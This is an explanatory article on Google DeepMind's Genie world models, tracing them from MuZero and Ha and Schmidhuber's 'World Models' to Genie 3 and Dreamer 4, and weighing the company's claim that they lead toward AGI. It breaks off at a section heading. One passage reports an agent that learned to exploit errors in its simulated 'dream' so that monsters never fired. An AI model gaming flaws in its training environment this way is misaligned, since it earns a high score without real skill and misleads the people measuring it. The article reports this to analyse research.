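# Google DeepMind's claim that Project Genie is a step toward general AI

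## What a world model is, and what Google DeepMind claims for it

Project Genie is a web app from Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory. A user describes a place in words or supplies a picture, then moves through it while an AI model produces the view frame by frame. The app opened on 29 January 2026 to adult subscribers of the Google AI Ultra plan in the United States. The launch post, *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026), tied the underlying model, Genie 3, to the company's mission of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can.

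The app runs on a *world model*, which is its link to that mission. The idea comes from research on how machines learn to act.

### Agents, policies and predictions

An *agent* is an AI system that observes an environment and chooses actions to reach a goal. A chess program is an agent, and so is a robot arm with a camera. *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026), an essay by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the company World Labs, describes the loop in which every agent works. The environment has a *state*, a complete description of every object, position and velocity at a given moment. The agent receives only *observations*, such as camera frames, which show part of the state. Each action changes the state, and the agent then receives a new observation.

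An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to turn what it observes into actions. Training an agent mostly means improving its policy, often by letting the agent act many times and reinforcing the actions that brought it closer to the goal.

A *world model* is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions. A policy takes in observations and gives out an action. A world model takes in actions and gives out the next observation, or more exactly a probability for each observation that might come next. With $o$ for observations and $a$ for actions, it estimates

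$$P(o_{t+1} \mid o_1,\dots,o_t,\ a_1,\dots,a_t).$$

A world model estimates how likely each possible next view is, given everything the agent has seen and done up to moment $t$. Shlomi Fruchter, who co-leads the Genie work, compared world models to language models in an interview for Google's *Ask a Techspert* soon after the launch. A world model learns about an environment by predicting what happens next in it, much as a language model learns about language by predicting the next word.

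Suppose a robot arm stands over a table with a cup 10 centimetres from the edge. The table is either dry or wet, and the camera cannot show which. On a dry table, a nudge moves the cup 3 centimetres nine times in ten and 6 centimetres one time in ten. On a wet table, those odds are reversed. The robot starts with no reason to favour dry or wet. It nudges the cup once, and the cup slides 6 centimetres, leaving it 4 centimetres from the edge. What will the camera show after a second nudge?

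The latest frame shows a cup and an edge but not whether the table is wet, so a model that used only that frame would give even odds of a fall. A slide of 6 centimetres is nine times as likely on a wet table as on a dry one, so the first slide raises the probability of a wet table from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability that the next nudge sends the cup over is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. That is why the formula includes all past observations and actions, not just the latest frame.

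The same arithmetic covers any environment. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), sets out its ingredients: a belief $b_t(s_t)$ about which hidden state the environment is in, a transition probability $P^*(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ for how an action changes that state, and an observation probability $O(o_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1})$ for what the agent then sees. Together they give the prediction:

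$$P(o_{t+1} \mid \text{history}) = \sum_{s_{t+1}} O(o_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1}) \sum_{s_t} P^*(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, b_t(s_t).$$

In the cup example, the belief is the 0.9 probability that the table is wet, and the transition probabilities are the odds of each slide. A world model has to learn an approximation of the true $P^*$ from data.

To look more than one step ahead, the model treats its own predicted observation as real and predicts again. A run of such steps is called a *rollout*. Mistakes build up over a rollout because each step starts from the previous step's output. If a model produces 24 frames a second and gets each one right with probability 99.9 per cent, independently of the rest, it has about a 24 per cent chance of completing a one-minute rollout (1,440 frames) without an error. This figure is only an illustration, because real errors are not independent and a model can recover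 from some of them. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, cite accumulating inaccuracies as the reason generating a world step by step is generally harder than generating a whole video.

### Two things called a world model

The robot could use such predictions to decide what to do. Before touching the cup, it would run one rollout for nudging it, one for pulling it back and one for leaving it alone, then choose the action with the best predicted outcome. In this sense the world model is part of the agent. *K-PWM* (2026), a paper on robot control, illustrates the idea with a child who expects a scolding after breaking a vase and a dog that expects food for standing on its hind legs.

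These internal predictions need not be pictures, since nobody has to look at them. In the usual design, described in *A Comprehensive Survey on World Models for Embodied AI* (2025), the system compresses camera images into a compact set of numbers, predicts how those numbers will change under different actions, and lets a planner or policy use these predictions to choose what to do. For the cup, the numbers might represent the distance to the edge and the slipperiness of the table, but not the pattern on the cup. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) concludes from two earlier systems, PlaNet and Dreamer, that a world model does not have to reconstruct every detail of the world.

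In the other sense of the term, a world model is outside the agent and replaces the table, the cup and the camera. A robot's policy, or a person at a keyboard, sends it an action and gets a picture back. The pictures now matter a great deal, because they are all the policy or person can see of the environment. A *generated world* is an environment that a world model produces in this way, frame by frame, as someone acts in it.

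Genie 3 is a world model in this outward sense. Parker-Holder and Fruchter tried it with SIMA, Google DeepMind's agent for 3D virtual settings. They gave SIMA a goal, and SIMA sent navigation actions to Genie 3, which generated what followed without being given the goal. SIMA moved through the generated world as a human user of Project Genie does.

One model can in principle do both jobs, since an agent can consult an outside simulator before it acts. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) studies that arrangement and uses "simulator" and "world model" interchangeably. But success at one job is weak evidence of success at the other. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* describes failures in both directions: a model may hold a compact state that is good enough for decisions but render it badly, and a video generator may produce realistic futures but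 fail to track hidden facts needed for control, such as the wet table.

Google DeepMind's definition combines the two senses. Parker-Holder and Fruchter define world models as systems that "use their understanding of the world to simulate aspects of it", which lets agents predict how an environment will evolve and how their actions will affect it. The first part fits an environment that agents enter, while the second sounds more like an agent thinking ahead. Readers of the company's statements about AGI therefore have to check which sense each one uses.

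### How it differs from a video generator and a game engine

A video generator takes a description and returns a finished clip. In the notation above, it estimates $P(o_1,\dots,o_T \mid \text{prompt})$, which doesn't include actions, so a viewer cannot decide three seconds in to turn left. An interactive world model allows that choice, so it has to generate each frame after the user's latest input arrives, several times a second. If the user walks back to where they were a minute ago, the model also has to use the earlier frames to show the same place again.

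A game engine, the software underneath most video games, does respond to actions, but it follows rules that programmers wrote. It stores the cup as an entry with a position and a mass, computes its motion from those rules, and then draws it. The entry stays in memory when the player looks away, so the cup is still there when the player looks back. In Google's interview, Fruchter says that Genie simulates everything "end to end, with no game engine running in the background", so nobody wrote a rule that a ball rolls when someone bumps into it.

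This lets a user ask Genie for almost any scene without an artist having to build it, but nothing guarantees that the cup will still be there after a glance away, or that it will fall at the right speed. Researchers use *consistency* to mean the degree to which a generated world keeps its objects and layout when they leave view and return. Genie 3 has some consistency, which Parker-Holder and Fruchter call an emergent capability. They contrast it with methods that need an explicit 3D representation to do the same.

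How much this matters is disputed. In an essay, World Labs sorts world models by their output. Renderers output images for people to look at, simulators output the state itself in a form that programs can compute on, and planners output actions. The essay classes Genie 3 as a renderer because it "produces what a viewer would see, not what is", and adds that renderers cannot be trusted to train a robot. World Labs has an interest in this distinction because its own product, Marble, exports geometry that a physics engine can use, though it also classes another of its systems, RTFM, with Genie 3. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* also classes Genie 3 as a model that works at the level of images, but places it partway toward structured 3D representation and credits it with supporting agent training. Experiments, rather than classifications, are needed to establish whether agents learn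 anything useful in Genie 3.

### What Google DeepMind means by AGI

The company's main definition comes from Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper that proposes "Levels of AGI". It rates a system by generality, the range of tasks it can handle, and by performance, how well it does them next to people. Above a level for software with no AI in it, the levels are:

- Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person
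- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone

A system reaches a level of general AI when it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, uses "AGI" without a qualifier for the Competent level, which it describes as median human performance on most cognitive tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides general intelligence into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. It proposes scoring AI systems on each faculty against a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Other companies define AGI differently. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines it as systems that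 outperform people at most economically valuable work.

Google DeepMind's definition of AGI does not mention world models. Morris and colleagues define AGI by what a system can do and leave open how it does it, and Burnell and colleagues follow the same principle. Morris and colleagues also hold that physical skills make a system more general but should not be a prerequisite for AGI, though they allow that a system might need contact with the physical world to gain the knowledge some cognitive tasks require. The claim that AGI needs a model of the physical world is therefore a claim about how to reach a certain level of performance, and it could be false.

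### Three claims in one

The company's case for Genie combines three claims:

1. AGI needs a model of the physical world.
2. Generated worlds are a good place to train and test agents.
3. The Genie models are progress along that path.

The Decoder quotes Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, as writing that building world models "has always been the plan" for getting to AGI. That doesn't mean they are necessary for AGI, since a lab can have good reasons to choose one approach when others exist. The launch post goes further, stating that building AGI requires systems that can navigate the diversity of the real world. But this is a requirement on what the finished system can do, and showing that it calls for a world model takes a further argument.

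The second claim concerns the supply of training environments. When it announced Genie 2, Google DeepMind (2024) wrote that a lack of rich and varied ones had held back more general embodied agents, meaning agents that act through a simulated or robotic body. Jack Parker-Holder, the other co-lead of Genie, points out in the interview with Fruchter that practice in the real world is dangerous and costly. A model that can generate new worlds on request would remove the shortage, provided that what agents learn there still works elsewhere. In the company's best-known phrase, Parker-Holder and Fruchter call world models "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI" because they make an unlimited supply of training environments possible. That argument concerns the outward sense of "world model" and does not imply that an agent must have such a model inside itself.

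The third claim is about particular systems, Genie 3 and now Genie 4, which *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced on 27 October 2026. Google DeepMind's product page, also titled *Genie 4*, now applies the stepping-stone phrase to the ability to explore an unlimited range of realistic environments, and the promised benefit is agents that work in the physical world. The company's definition of AGI does not require physical work. A robot that learned in Genie's worlds and then did well in a real kitchen would be strong evidence for the second claim, but would show much less about the first.

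Each claim could be true without the others. AGI might need a model of the physical world that agents build internally, from ordinary video or their own experience, without training in generated worlds. The AI researcher Yann LeCun's position leans that way. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* reports his view that a model should predict in a compressed form because reconstructing every pixel wastes its capacity. Or generated worlds might be excellent for training warehouse robots, while AGI, a matter of cognitive tasks, comes from text and computer code. The Genie models might also contribute in a way nobody intended, if what they learn about objects and motion proves useful inside an agent even though agents train poorly in the worlds they generate. And the first two claims could both be true while the third is false, if agents need worlds with the explicit geometry and physics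 that Genie lacks.

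## From game-playing programs to Genie 3, 2010 to August 2025

Demis Hassabis worked on simulated worlds long before he co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010. The Decoder reports that at 17 he was designing AI for games such as *Theme Park*, in which the player runs an amusement park. In a July 2025 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*), he said that all the games he made were open-world games, where a simulation adapts to how each person plays. Such games are hard to program because their makers need to have content ready wherever the player goes. A model that generates the scenery as the player arrives would remove that problem, so it has an obvious appeal to a former game designer. Genie's connection to general AI is less direct, and comes from two lines of research that use learned models for different purposes.

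### MuZero and the model inside the agent

DeepMind became known for programs that play games. *Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) traces the company's work from Atari video games through the Go program AlphaGo to AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II. It says that games are a safe place to test AI and make progress easy to measure.

The most successful Atari programs of the 2010s were *model-free*. They chose actions based on the current screen and adjusted their policies according to the score, without predicting what the screen would show next. AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero did look ahead, trying out sequences of moves before playing one. They could do this because programmers had supplied the rules of the game, which specify exactly how each move changes the board. Nobody can write such complete rules for a physical setting like a kitchen.

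Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced MuZero, a program that learned its own simulator. Hassabis was one of the authors. MuZero has three learned functions:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k).$$

MuZero's function $h$ turns the board or screen into a set of numbers, $s^0$. The function $g$ takes those numbers and a possible move, then predicts the numbers for the next position and the points $r$ the move would earn. The function $f$ estimates which moves from a given position are promising ($p$) and how well the game will go from there ($v$). MuZero ran 800 simulations with these functions before each move in Go and favoured the moves its search had visited most. In training, the team compared the predictions for five steps ahead with what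 happened in play and adjusted all three functions together.

Nothing in this training requires $s$ to describe a picture, so MuZero can ignore any detail that doesn't affect the score.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi (Japanese chess) and slightly exceeded it at Go, although only AlphaZero was given the rules. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041 per cent of a human tester's, against 1,921 per cent for the best earlier program, R2D2. In Go, MuZero's search with its learned model worked as well as a search with the true rules, even at 10 seconds per move. In Atari, more search helped only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulations. "Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model" suggests that the learned model was less accurate in Atari.

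All this is good evidence for building a world model into an agent, but it doesn't support generating pictures. The MuZero paper, by Schrittwieser and colleagues, argues against doing so because planning in pixels was computationally intractable in large problems, and models that could reconstruct the pixels used most of their capacity on "potentially irrelevant detail". Yann LeCun makes much the same criticism of models like Genie.

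Hassabis now describes the company's history as more continuous than this. In the July 2025 interview he said that both AlphaGo and AlphaFold, the company's program for predicting protein shapes, worked by building a model of an environment and using it to guide a search. This is a looser use of "model", since AlphaGo had the rules of Go from the start and learned which moves and positions were worth examining.

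### Training an agent inside a learned game

The idea of training an agent inside a learned model owes more to *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). David Ha worked at Google Brain, then separate from DeepMind, and Jürgen Schmidhuber at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA. In 1990, Schmidhuber had proposed pairing a controller with a learned model of its environment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits the 2018 paper with being the first to make training inside such a model work at scale from raw images.

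Their main test used a scenario from the shooting game Doom, in which monsters across a room throw fireballs and the player survives by dodging. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, or about a minute. The system had three parts:

- V, for vision, compressed each frame into 64 numbers, $z_t$.
- M, for memory, predicted the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. It estimated $P(z_{t+1}, d_{t+1} \mid a_t, z_t, h_t)$, where $d$ marks death and $h_t$ is M's running summary of the past.
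- C, the controller, chose each action from $z_t$ and $h_t$. It had only 1,088 adjustable parameters, against about six million in V and M together.

Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 episodes of random play, including every action, and trained V and M on them. C then played in M's predictions, which they call a dream, instead of the real game. An evolutionary algorithm kept the versions of C that survived longest. Finally, they put C into the real game.

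At first, the agent learned to exploit M's mistakes. It found ways of moving that stopped the monsters in the dream from ever firing, or that made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither trick works in Doom. As a remedy, Ha and Schmidhuber made M's predictions more random by raising a setting called the temperature, so that the agent could no longer rely on a particular error. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures:

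| Temperature | Score in the dream | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

In the real game, random play scored 210 and the best entry on the public leaderboard scored 820. The controller trained in the 1.15 dream beat both, so an agent can learn a skill in a generated world and use it outside. But the controllers with nearly perfect dream scores did no better than random play. A high score in a generated world is weak evidence of skill, because training rewards the agent for finding the model's errors as well as for solving the task. Ha and Schmidhuber could tell that 1.15 was the right temperature only from the last column, which they could fill in because they had the real game to test on.

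*World Models* also needed the real game, with a record of every action, to build its simulated "dream", so its method could replace an existing environment but not supply new ones. Researchers later improved the agents. The Dreamer systems, for example, trained vision and memory together as one model. The reading list that accompanies an August 2025 interview with Parker-Holder and Fruchter includes *World Models* and three Dreamer papers, but not MuZero.

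### Genie 1: actions from unlabelled video

The internet has a vast amount of gameplay video, but almost none of it records which buttons the players pressed. In *Genie*, Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) trained a controllable model without that information. They searched public videos for 2D platform games, in which a character seen from the side runs and jumps through a landscape, and collected 55 million clips of 16 seconds each. Filtering left 6.8 million clips, about 30,000 hours, at 160 by 90 pixels and 10 frames a second.

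The first component is a *video tokenizer*, which turns each frame into a grid of tokens. Each token is one of 1,024 codes and covers a small patch of the image. The 942 billion training tokens work out to about 920 per frame.

The second component, the *latent action model*, recovers the missing actions. "Latent" means that nobody observes them directly. An encoder looks at the frames so far and also at the next frame, and it may pass on just one of eight codes. A decoder sees the frames so far and the code, and has to reconstruct the next frame:

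$$\tilde a_t = \text{encoder}(x_1,\dots,x_t,\,x_{t+1}), \qquad \hat x_{t+1} = \text{decoder}(x_1,\dots,x_t,\,\tilde a_1,\dots,\tilde a_t).$$

Suppose a character stands at the edge of a pit. The decoder can predict from earlier frames what the pit and the sky will look like, but not whether the character will jump, step back or stand still. The encoder has only eight codes, so it does best by using them for what the earlier frames don't determine, which in a platform game is mostly what the player did. If it could send a long message, it would send the next frame itself, and the codes would reveal nothing about actions.

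Training makes each code stand for whatever change most helps the decoder, but that change may not be a player's action. In a platform game, one character causes most of the unpredictable changes, but in a street full of cars and pedestrians, many things change at once for unrelated reasons.

The third component is the *dynamics model*, which takes the tokens of past frames and the codes for past actions and predicts the tokens of the next frame. In training, it learned to fill in tokens that the team had hidden at random. To produce a frame, it fills in the tokens over 25 passes, and the tokenizer turns them back into an image. Bruce and colleagues trained dynamics models from 40 million to 2.7 billion parameters, found that the error fell with each increase in size, and built one with 10.1 billion. The whole system had 10.7 billion parameters, and the final training run used 256 of Google's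 TPU chips.

To play, a user supplies a starting image, which can be a photograph or a child's sketch, and picks a number from 0 to 7 at each step. These choices replace the encoder. The user doesn't know at first what each number does, but each number has the same effect from one image to the next. Bruce and colleagues compare this to learning the buttons on a new controller. They also trained a 2.5-billion-parameter version on robot videos without the action records, and found codes that consistently moved the robot arm down, up or left.

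Inferring actions from video was not new. *VideoWorld* (2025) describes a similar method called LAPO, and Bruce and colleagues cite work on imitation from 2019. Their contribution was doing it at scale and making the result playable.

The Genie 1 paper includes one experiment with agents. Bruce and colleagues took videos of expert play in CoinRun, a platform game used in research, and had the latent action model label each step with a code. They trained a policy to predict those codes, then used 200 examples with real button presses to match each code to a button. The policy completed as many levels as one trained on the true actions throughout, which is good evidence that the codes correspond to real actions. But the agent learned from recordings of the real game and never practised in a world generated by Genie. Bruce and colleagues wrote only that they believed Genie "could one day" be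 used that way, as a model for training generalist agents.

Genie 1 was far from ready for that in February 2024. It produced about one frame a second and could use only the last 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of play at the training speed, so a platform that left the screen for two seconds could come back in a different place.

### Genie 2: 3D worlds and a "limitless curriculum"

Other laboratories and other Google researchers soon built playable models too. *From Masks to Worlds* (2025), a survey of the field, lists GameNGen and Oasis among the real-time systems of 2024. GameNGen reproduced only *Doom*, and Oasis generated only *Minecraft*.

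Google DeepMind announced Genie 2 on 4 December 2024. It generated many kinds of 3D worlds from a single image, and a person or an agent could move through them with a keyboard and mouse. According to Parker-Holder and colleagues, it could keep a world consistent for up to a minute, though most of their examples lasted 10 to 20 seconds. It could also redraw parts of a scene that had gone out of view.

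Genie 2 is a *diffusion* model. To make each frame, it starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps, guided by the earlier frames and the latest action, until an image remains. It does this on compressed frames and then decodes the result. Parker-Holder and colleagues strengthened the effect of the user's actions with a standard technique called classifier-free guidance. At each step the model makes one noise estimate with the action, $\epsilon_a$, and one without it, $\epsilon_0$, and combines them:

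$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_0 + w\,(\epsilon_a - \epsilon_0).$$

A weight $w$ above 1 exaggerates the action's effect. If pressing "left" would shift the picture only slightly, guidance makes it shift more. These steps take time, and the full model did not run in real time. A faster version, trained to imitate it, ran in real time at lower quality.

In the announcement, Parker-Holder and colleagues also wrote that Genie 2 could let researchers train and test future agents in "a limitless curriculum of novel worlds". In this field, a *curriculum* is a series of training tasks, often ordered from easy to hard. As a demonstration, they had the SIMA agent follow instructions to open a red door and a blue door in a generated scene. SIMA could already follow such instructions, so the demonstration tested an agent rather than training one.

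An agent learning by trial and error needs to know when it has succeeded, as well as a supply of worlds to practise in. MuZero's model predicted points, and Ha and Schmidhuber's predicted death, but Genie 2 produced only the next view, so something else would have to judge whether the agent had opened the right door. The length of the worlds mattered too, because an agent can't practise a five-minute task in a world that lasts 20 seconds. Genie 2 also made mistakes of the kind that Ha and Schmidhuber's agent had exploited. In one outtake from the announcement, a ghost appears in a garden while the player does nothing.

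### Genie 3: a world in real time

Genie 3 followed on 5 August 2025. It was the first of the three to combine general 3D worlds with real-time control at full quality, and it started from a text description instead of an image.

| | Genie 1 | Genie 2 | Genie 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | February 2024 | December 2024 | August 2025 |
| Worlds | 2D | 3D | 3D |
| Image size | 160 × 90 in training | 360p | 720p |
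| Speed | About 1 frame a second | Real time only at reduced quality | 24 frames a second |
| Consistency | 16 frames of memory | Up to a minute, mostly 10–20 seconds | A few minutes, with visual memory of up to a minute |

The last row gives two durations for Genie 3. A world stays largely consistent for several minutes, but the model's memory of what a place looked like goes back only about one minute. A user who returns to a courtyard after 50 seconds should find it the same, but if the user is away for three minutes, the model may have to generate it again, and the new version may look plausible without matching the old one.

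Like its predecessors, Genie 3 generates each frame from the earlier frames and the user's actions. It runs at 24 frames a second, which leaves about 42 milliseconds to generate each frame. A minute of memory covers 1,440 frames, compared with 16 for Genie 1. In one of the company's examples, trees beside an ancient Greek temple look the same at the start, after 20 seconds and after 40 seconds, although they leave the view in between. In another, someone paints marks on a wall, looks away and looks back, and the marks are still there.

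Genie 3 also introduced what the company calls *promptable world events*. A user moving through a world can change it by typing an instruction, for example to add a character or new weather. Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state*, a report on the company's press briefing, describes a demonstration in which a prompt added a herd of deer to a ski slope, though the deer did not move very realistically. Researchers can use these events to create rare or dangerous situations on demand for training agents. Shlomi Fruchter gave the example of a pedestrian stepping out in front of a self-driving car.

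Parker-Holder and Fruchter listed five limitations in the announcement:

- An agent can perform only a narrow range of actions itself. Typed events can change much more, but they are not necessarily things the agent does.
- The model does not accurately simulate several independent agents interacting in one world.
- It can't reproduce real places with perfect geographic accuracy.
- Text in a scene is often legible only if the user's description included it.
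- A session lasts a few minutes, not hours.

The first two matter most for the AGI claim. A robot in a kitchen has to grasp, pour and wipe, and an agent that can only move around gets no practice at those. The real world is also full of people with their own plans. As for duration, Engadget reports that the company thought the model would need to sustain a world for hours to be truly useful. The public app that followed in January 2026 limited each generated world to 60 seconds.

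At the briefing, Jack Parker-Holder said that nobody would yet use Genie as their "sole training environment", but that it could already reveal unsafe behaviour in an agent before anyone deployed it. If an agent drives into a crowd on a generated street, that is worth knowing even if the street isn't realistic. However, an agent that behaves well in Genie may still fail where the real world differs.

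### What the company has not disclosed

Bruce and colleagues published Genie 1's design, parameter counts and training data in enough detail for others to build a small version, but the company did not release the trained model or the dataset. The Genie 2 announcement describes the type of model but not its size or how the team obtained the keyboard and mouse actions for training. The company disclosed even less about Genie 3. Parker-Holder and Fruchter wrote that real-time control had required "significant technical breakthroughs" but did not say what they were, nor did they give the model's size, its architecture, the amount of training data or the computing power used. *Matrix-Game 4.0* (2026), a paper on another playable model, cites a conference paper for Genie 1 but only the announcements for Genie 2 and Genie 3.

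In an on-stage interview in September 2025, Hassabis said that Genie 3 had learned from millions of videos, including YouTube videos, and from "some synthetic data from game engines" (transcript in The Singju Post, *AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science*, 2025). The synthetic data complicates the company's account of a model that worked out physics by watching. Genie 3 doesn't run on a game engine, but it learned partly from engines whose physics people had programmed. Without knowing the proportions, outsiders can't tell how much each source contributed. Hassabis also said that Genie 3's worlds stay consistent for "a minute or two", which is shorter than the several minutes in the announcement.

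The announcement also included recordings but no measurements of how often objects stayed in place or how often the model followed a command. Outside researchers have had to test Genie 3 by pressing keys and watching the result. *WorldRoamBench* (2026), a benchmark from June, ranked it first among the models tested in first-person view for memory, physics and overall score, but eighth for following actions and ninth for visual quality. The memory shown in the company's demonstrations therefore compared well with that of competitors, but precise control, which matters a great deal for training agents, was a relative weakness.

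### How the AGI claim grew

In February 2024, Bruce and colleagues presented Genie 1 as opening a path to "training generalist agents of the future". In December, Parker-Holder and colleagues still presented Genie 2 as a place to train agents, but they now linked that training to AGI. They wrote that Genie 2 was the path to solving the structural problem of how to train embodied agents safely while giving them "the breadth and generality required to progress towards AGI".

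Google made a different argument on 20 May 2025, when Hassabis set out a plan for a universal AI assistant at its developer conference, as SiliconANGLE's *With a flurry of new model features, Google outlines plan* (2025) reported. Google's accompanying post, *Our vision for building a universal AI assistant*, described work to turn Gemini 2.5 Pro, then the company's best general model, into a "world model" that could make plans and imagine new experiences, "just as the brain does". It cites Genie 2 and the company's Go and StarCraft programs as steps in this direction. But a model that plans by imagining outcomes is a world model inside an agent, like MuZero's, whereas Genie 2 was an environment for agents to enter.

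That month Hassabis also praised Veo 3, the company's new video generator, for how well it modelled "intuitive physics", the everyday sense of how objects and liquids behave. According to The Decoder, he believed that such models capture some of the real structure of the physical world, and in this context he called building world models the company's long-standing plan for reaching AGI. The Decoder connected his posts with a paper by Richard Sutton and David Silver, who had also worked on MuZero. They argue that AI should learn from its own experience instead of human data, with an internal model to predict the results of its actions.

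Veo 3 does not respond to actions. In the July interview, Hassabis said that making such videos interactive would start to get towards "what I would call a world model", and that a true AGI system would need one. He also said that Veo 3 had changed his view of what a system needs in order to understand intuitive physics. Five or ten years earlier, he would have expected it to need a body, or at least simulated actions, but now watching seemed to be enough.

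If he is right, it is more plausible that a model trained on video can simulate the physical world, but it is also more plausible that an AI system can learn physics without practising in a generated world. Practice would still matter for skills such as grasping a cup, which require acting as well as predicting, but Genie 3's range of actions is too narrow to include them.

The Genie 3 announcement in August, which included the "stepping stone" phrase, repeated the argument about practice. Parker-Holder and Fruchter expected the technology to play "a critical role as we push toward AGI". Six days later Google released a podcast interview with Hassabis, Google AI: Release Notes' *Demis Hassabis on shipping momentum, better evals and world models* (2025), which *Decoding DeepMind's Vision* quotes at length. Hassabis said the company was building Genie mainly because it wanted a model that understands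 the physics of the world, including how materials, liquids and living things behave. He described training data for robots and other agents as a further benefit.

Hassabis also predicted in the podcast that the company's specialised models would converge into a single "omni-model" able to do everything. Genie would then contribute to AGI in a second way, by adding its knowledge of the physical world to a general system like Gemini. But neither the May post nor the Genie 3 announcement explained how the company would combine the two, or offered evidence that a language model reasons better about the physical world after learning to generate virtual ones.

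## Training and testing agents in generated worlds

The second of Google DeepMind's three claims is the easiest to test by experiment, because researchers can train an agent in a generated world and see whether it gets better at something outside that world. Several teams have run all or part of such an experiment since August 2025. The best results came from narrower world models fitted to one game or one robot. The experiments with Genie itself are the least complete.

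### How an agent practises in a generated world

One task in Google DeepMind's experiments was to find a lollipop in a sweet shop. An agent can learn to do this through a loop of five steps:

1. A person or a language model writes the task.
2. The world model generates the first view of the shop.
3. The agent chooses an action, such as turning left, and the world model generates the next view. This repeats until time runs out.
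4. A judge, either a person or another model, scores the recording of the attempt.
5. A training program adjusts the agent's policy so that actions from high-scoring attempts become more likely and actions from low-scoring ones less likely.

Suppose the agent makes ten attempts and finds the lollipop in the three where it followed the counter. After the update, it follows the counter more often, so more of its next ten attempts succeed, even though nobody has shown it the route.

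A test uses only the first four steps and does not change the policy. The world model can also be less accurate than training requires. If flaws in the generated shop lower every agent's score by about ten points, the better agents still rank highest. Flaws matter more in training, because step 5 pushes the agent towards anything that raises its score, including exploiting those flaws. Evidence that a world model is good for testing is therefore only weak evidence that it is good for training.

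Google DeepMind informally tested SIMA in Genie 3's worlds in August 2025. Parker-Holder and Fruchter described the test as a check that the worlds were compatible with "future agent training". They published recordings of SIMA pursuing goals but no success rates.

### Dreamer 4 learns Minecraft from recordings

A month later, another Google DeepMind team trained and tested an agent using a different world model. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which learned to play Minecraft without interacting with the game during training. Its hardest goal was to obtain a diamond, which requires gathering wood, making tools and using them to dig up harder materials. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to do this, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

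The team first trained a world model on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, including the players' actions. Next they trained a policy to copy the players, and a reward model to predict when a player had completed a task such as obtaining an item. The policy then practised inside the world model's predictions, and the reward model scored its attempts.

Finally, the team ran the agent in the actual game for 1,000 one-hour episodes, each in a new landscape. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90 per cent of them and an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent, and it obtained a diamond in 0.7 per cent. That is a low rate, but no earlier agent had obtained a diamond by learning from recordings alone. OpenAI's VPT, trained on 270,000 hours of YouTube video, made sticks in 53 per cent of episodes and rarely got further. An agent the team built on Gemma 3, one of Google's openly available models, made an iron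 pickaxe in 11 per cent.

Hafner and colleagues also compared the finished agent with a copy that had skipped the practice stage. Both used the same recordings and world model, so any difference came from practice. The agent that had practised succeeded more often, especially with the harder items, and reached them sooner. This is good evidence that practice in a generated world can produce skill outside it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field with later updates, attributes the result to a world model accurate enough to train policies without mixing in real experience, though it runs more slowly than earlier Dreamer models.

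Outside the generated world, the agent was tested only in the game that the model had learned to imitate, so it never had to cope with an unfamiliar place with different rules. It also followed a fixed list of prompts from one item to the next, so it did not have to work out that a diamond requires an iron pickaxe.

Another of the team's experiments supports the idea behind Genie, that a model can learn mostly from video without recorded actions. When the team supplied actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, the model kept 85 per cent of the benefit of having all the actions by one measure of picture accuracy, and the full benefit by another. In a further run, they supplied actions only for Minecraft's ordinary landscape, and the model still responded well to commands in the game's two other dimensions, which look quite different and appeared in its training only as video without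 actions.

Hafner and colleagues, who built Dreamer 4, wrote that models like Genie 3 "still struggle to learn the precise physics of object interactions", which makes them less useful for training agents. They could not measure this directly in Genie 3, because their comparison asked people to complete 16 tasks inside various world models, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and Genie 3 accepted only camera movements and one general "interact" button. People completed 14 of the tasks in Dreamer 4's world model and 5 in the larger version of Oasis, which tended to add structures that the player had not built. Hafner and colleagues had their own design to promote, but they also worked at the company that made Genie. Their model is also limited, since it covers one game and uses only the last 9.6 seconds of play, compared with about a minute for Genie 3.

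### SIMA 2, and what Gemini lost by learning to act

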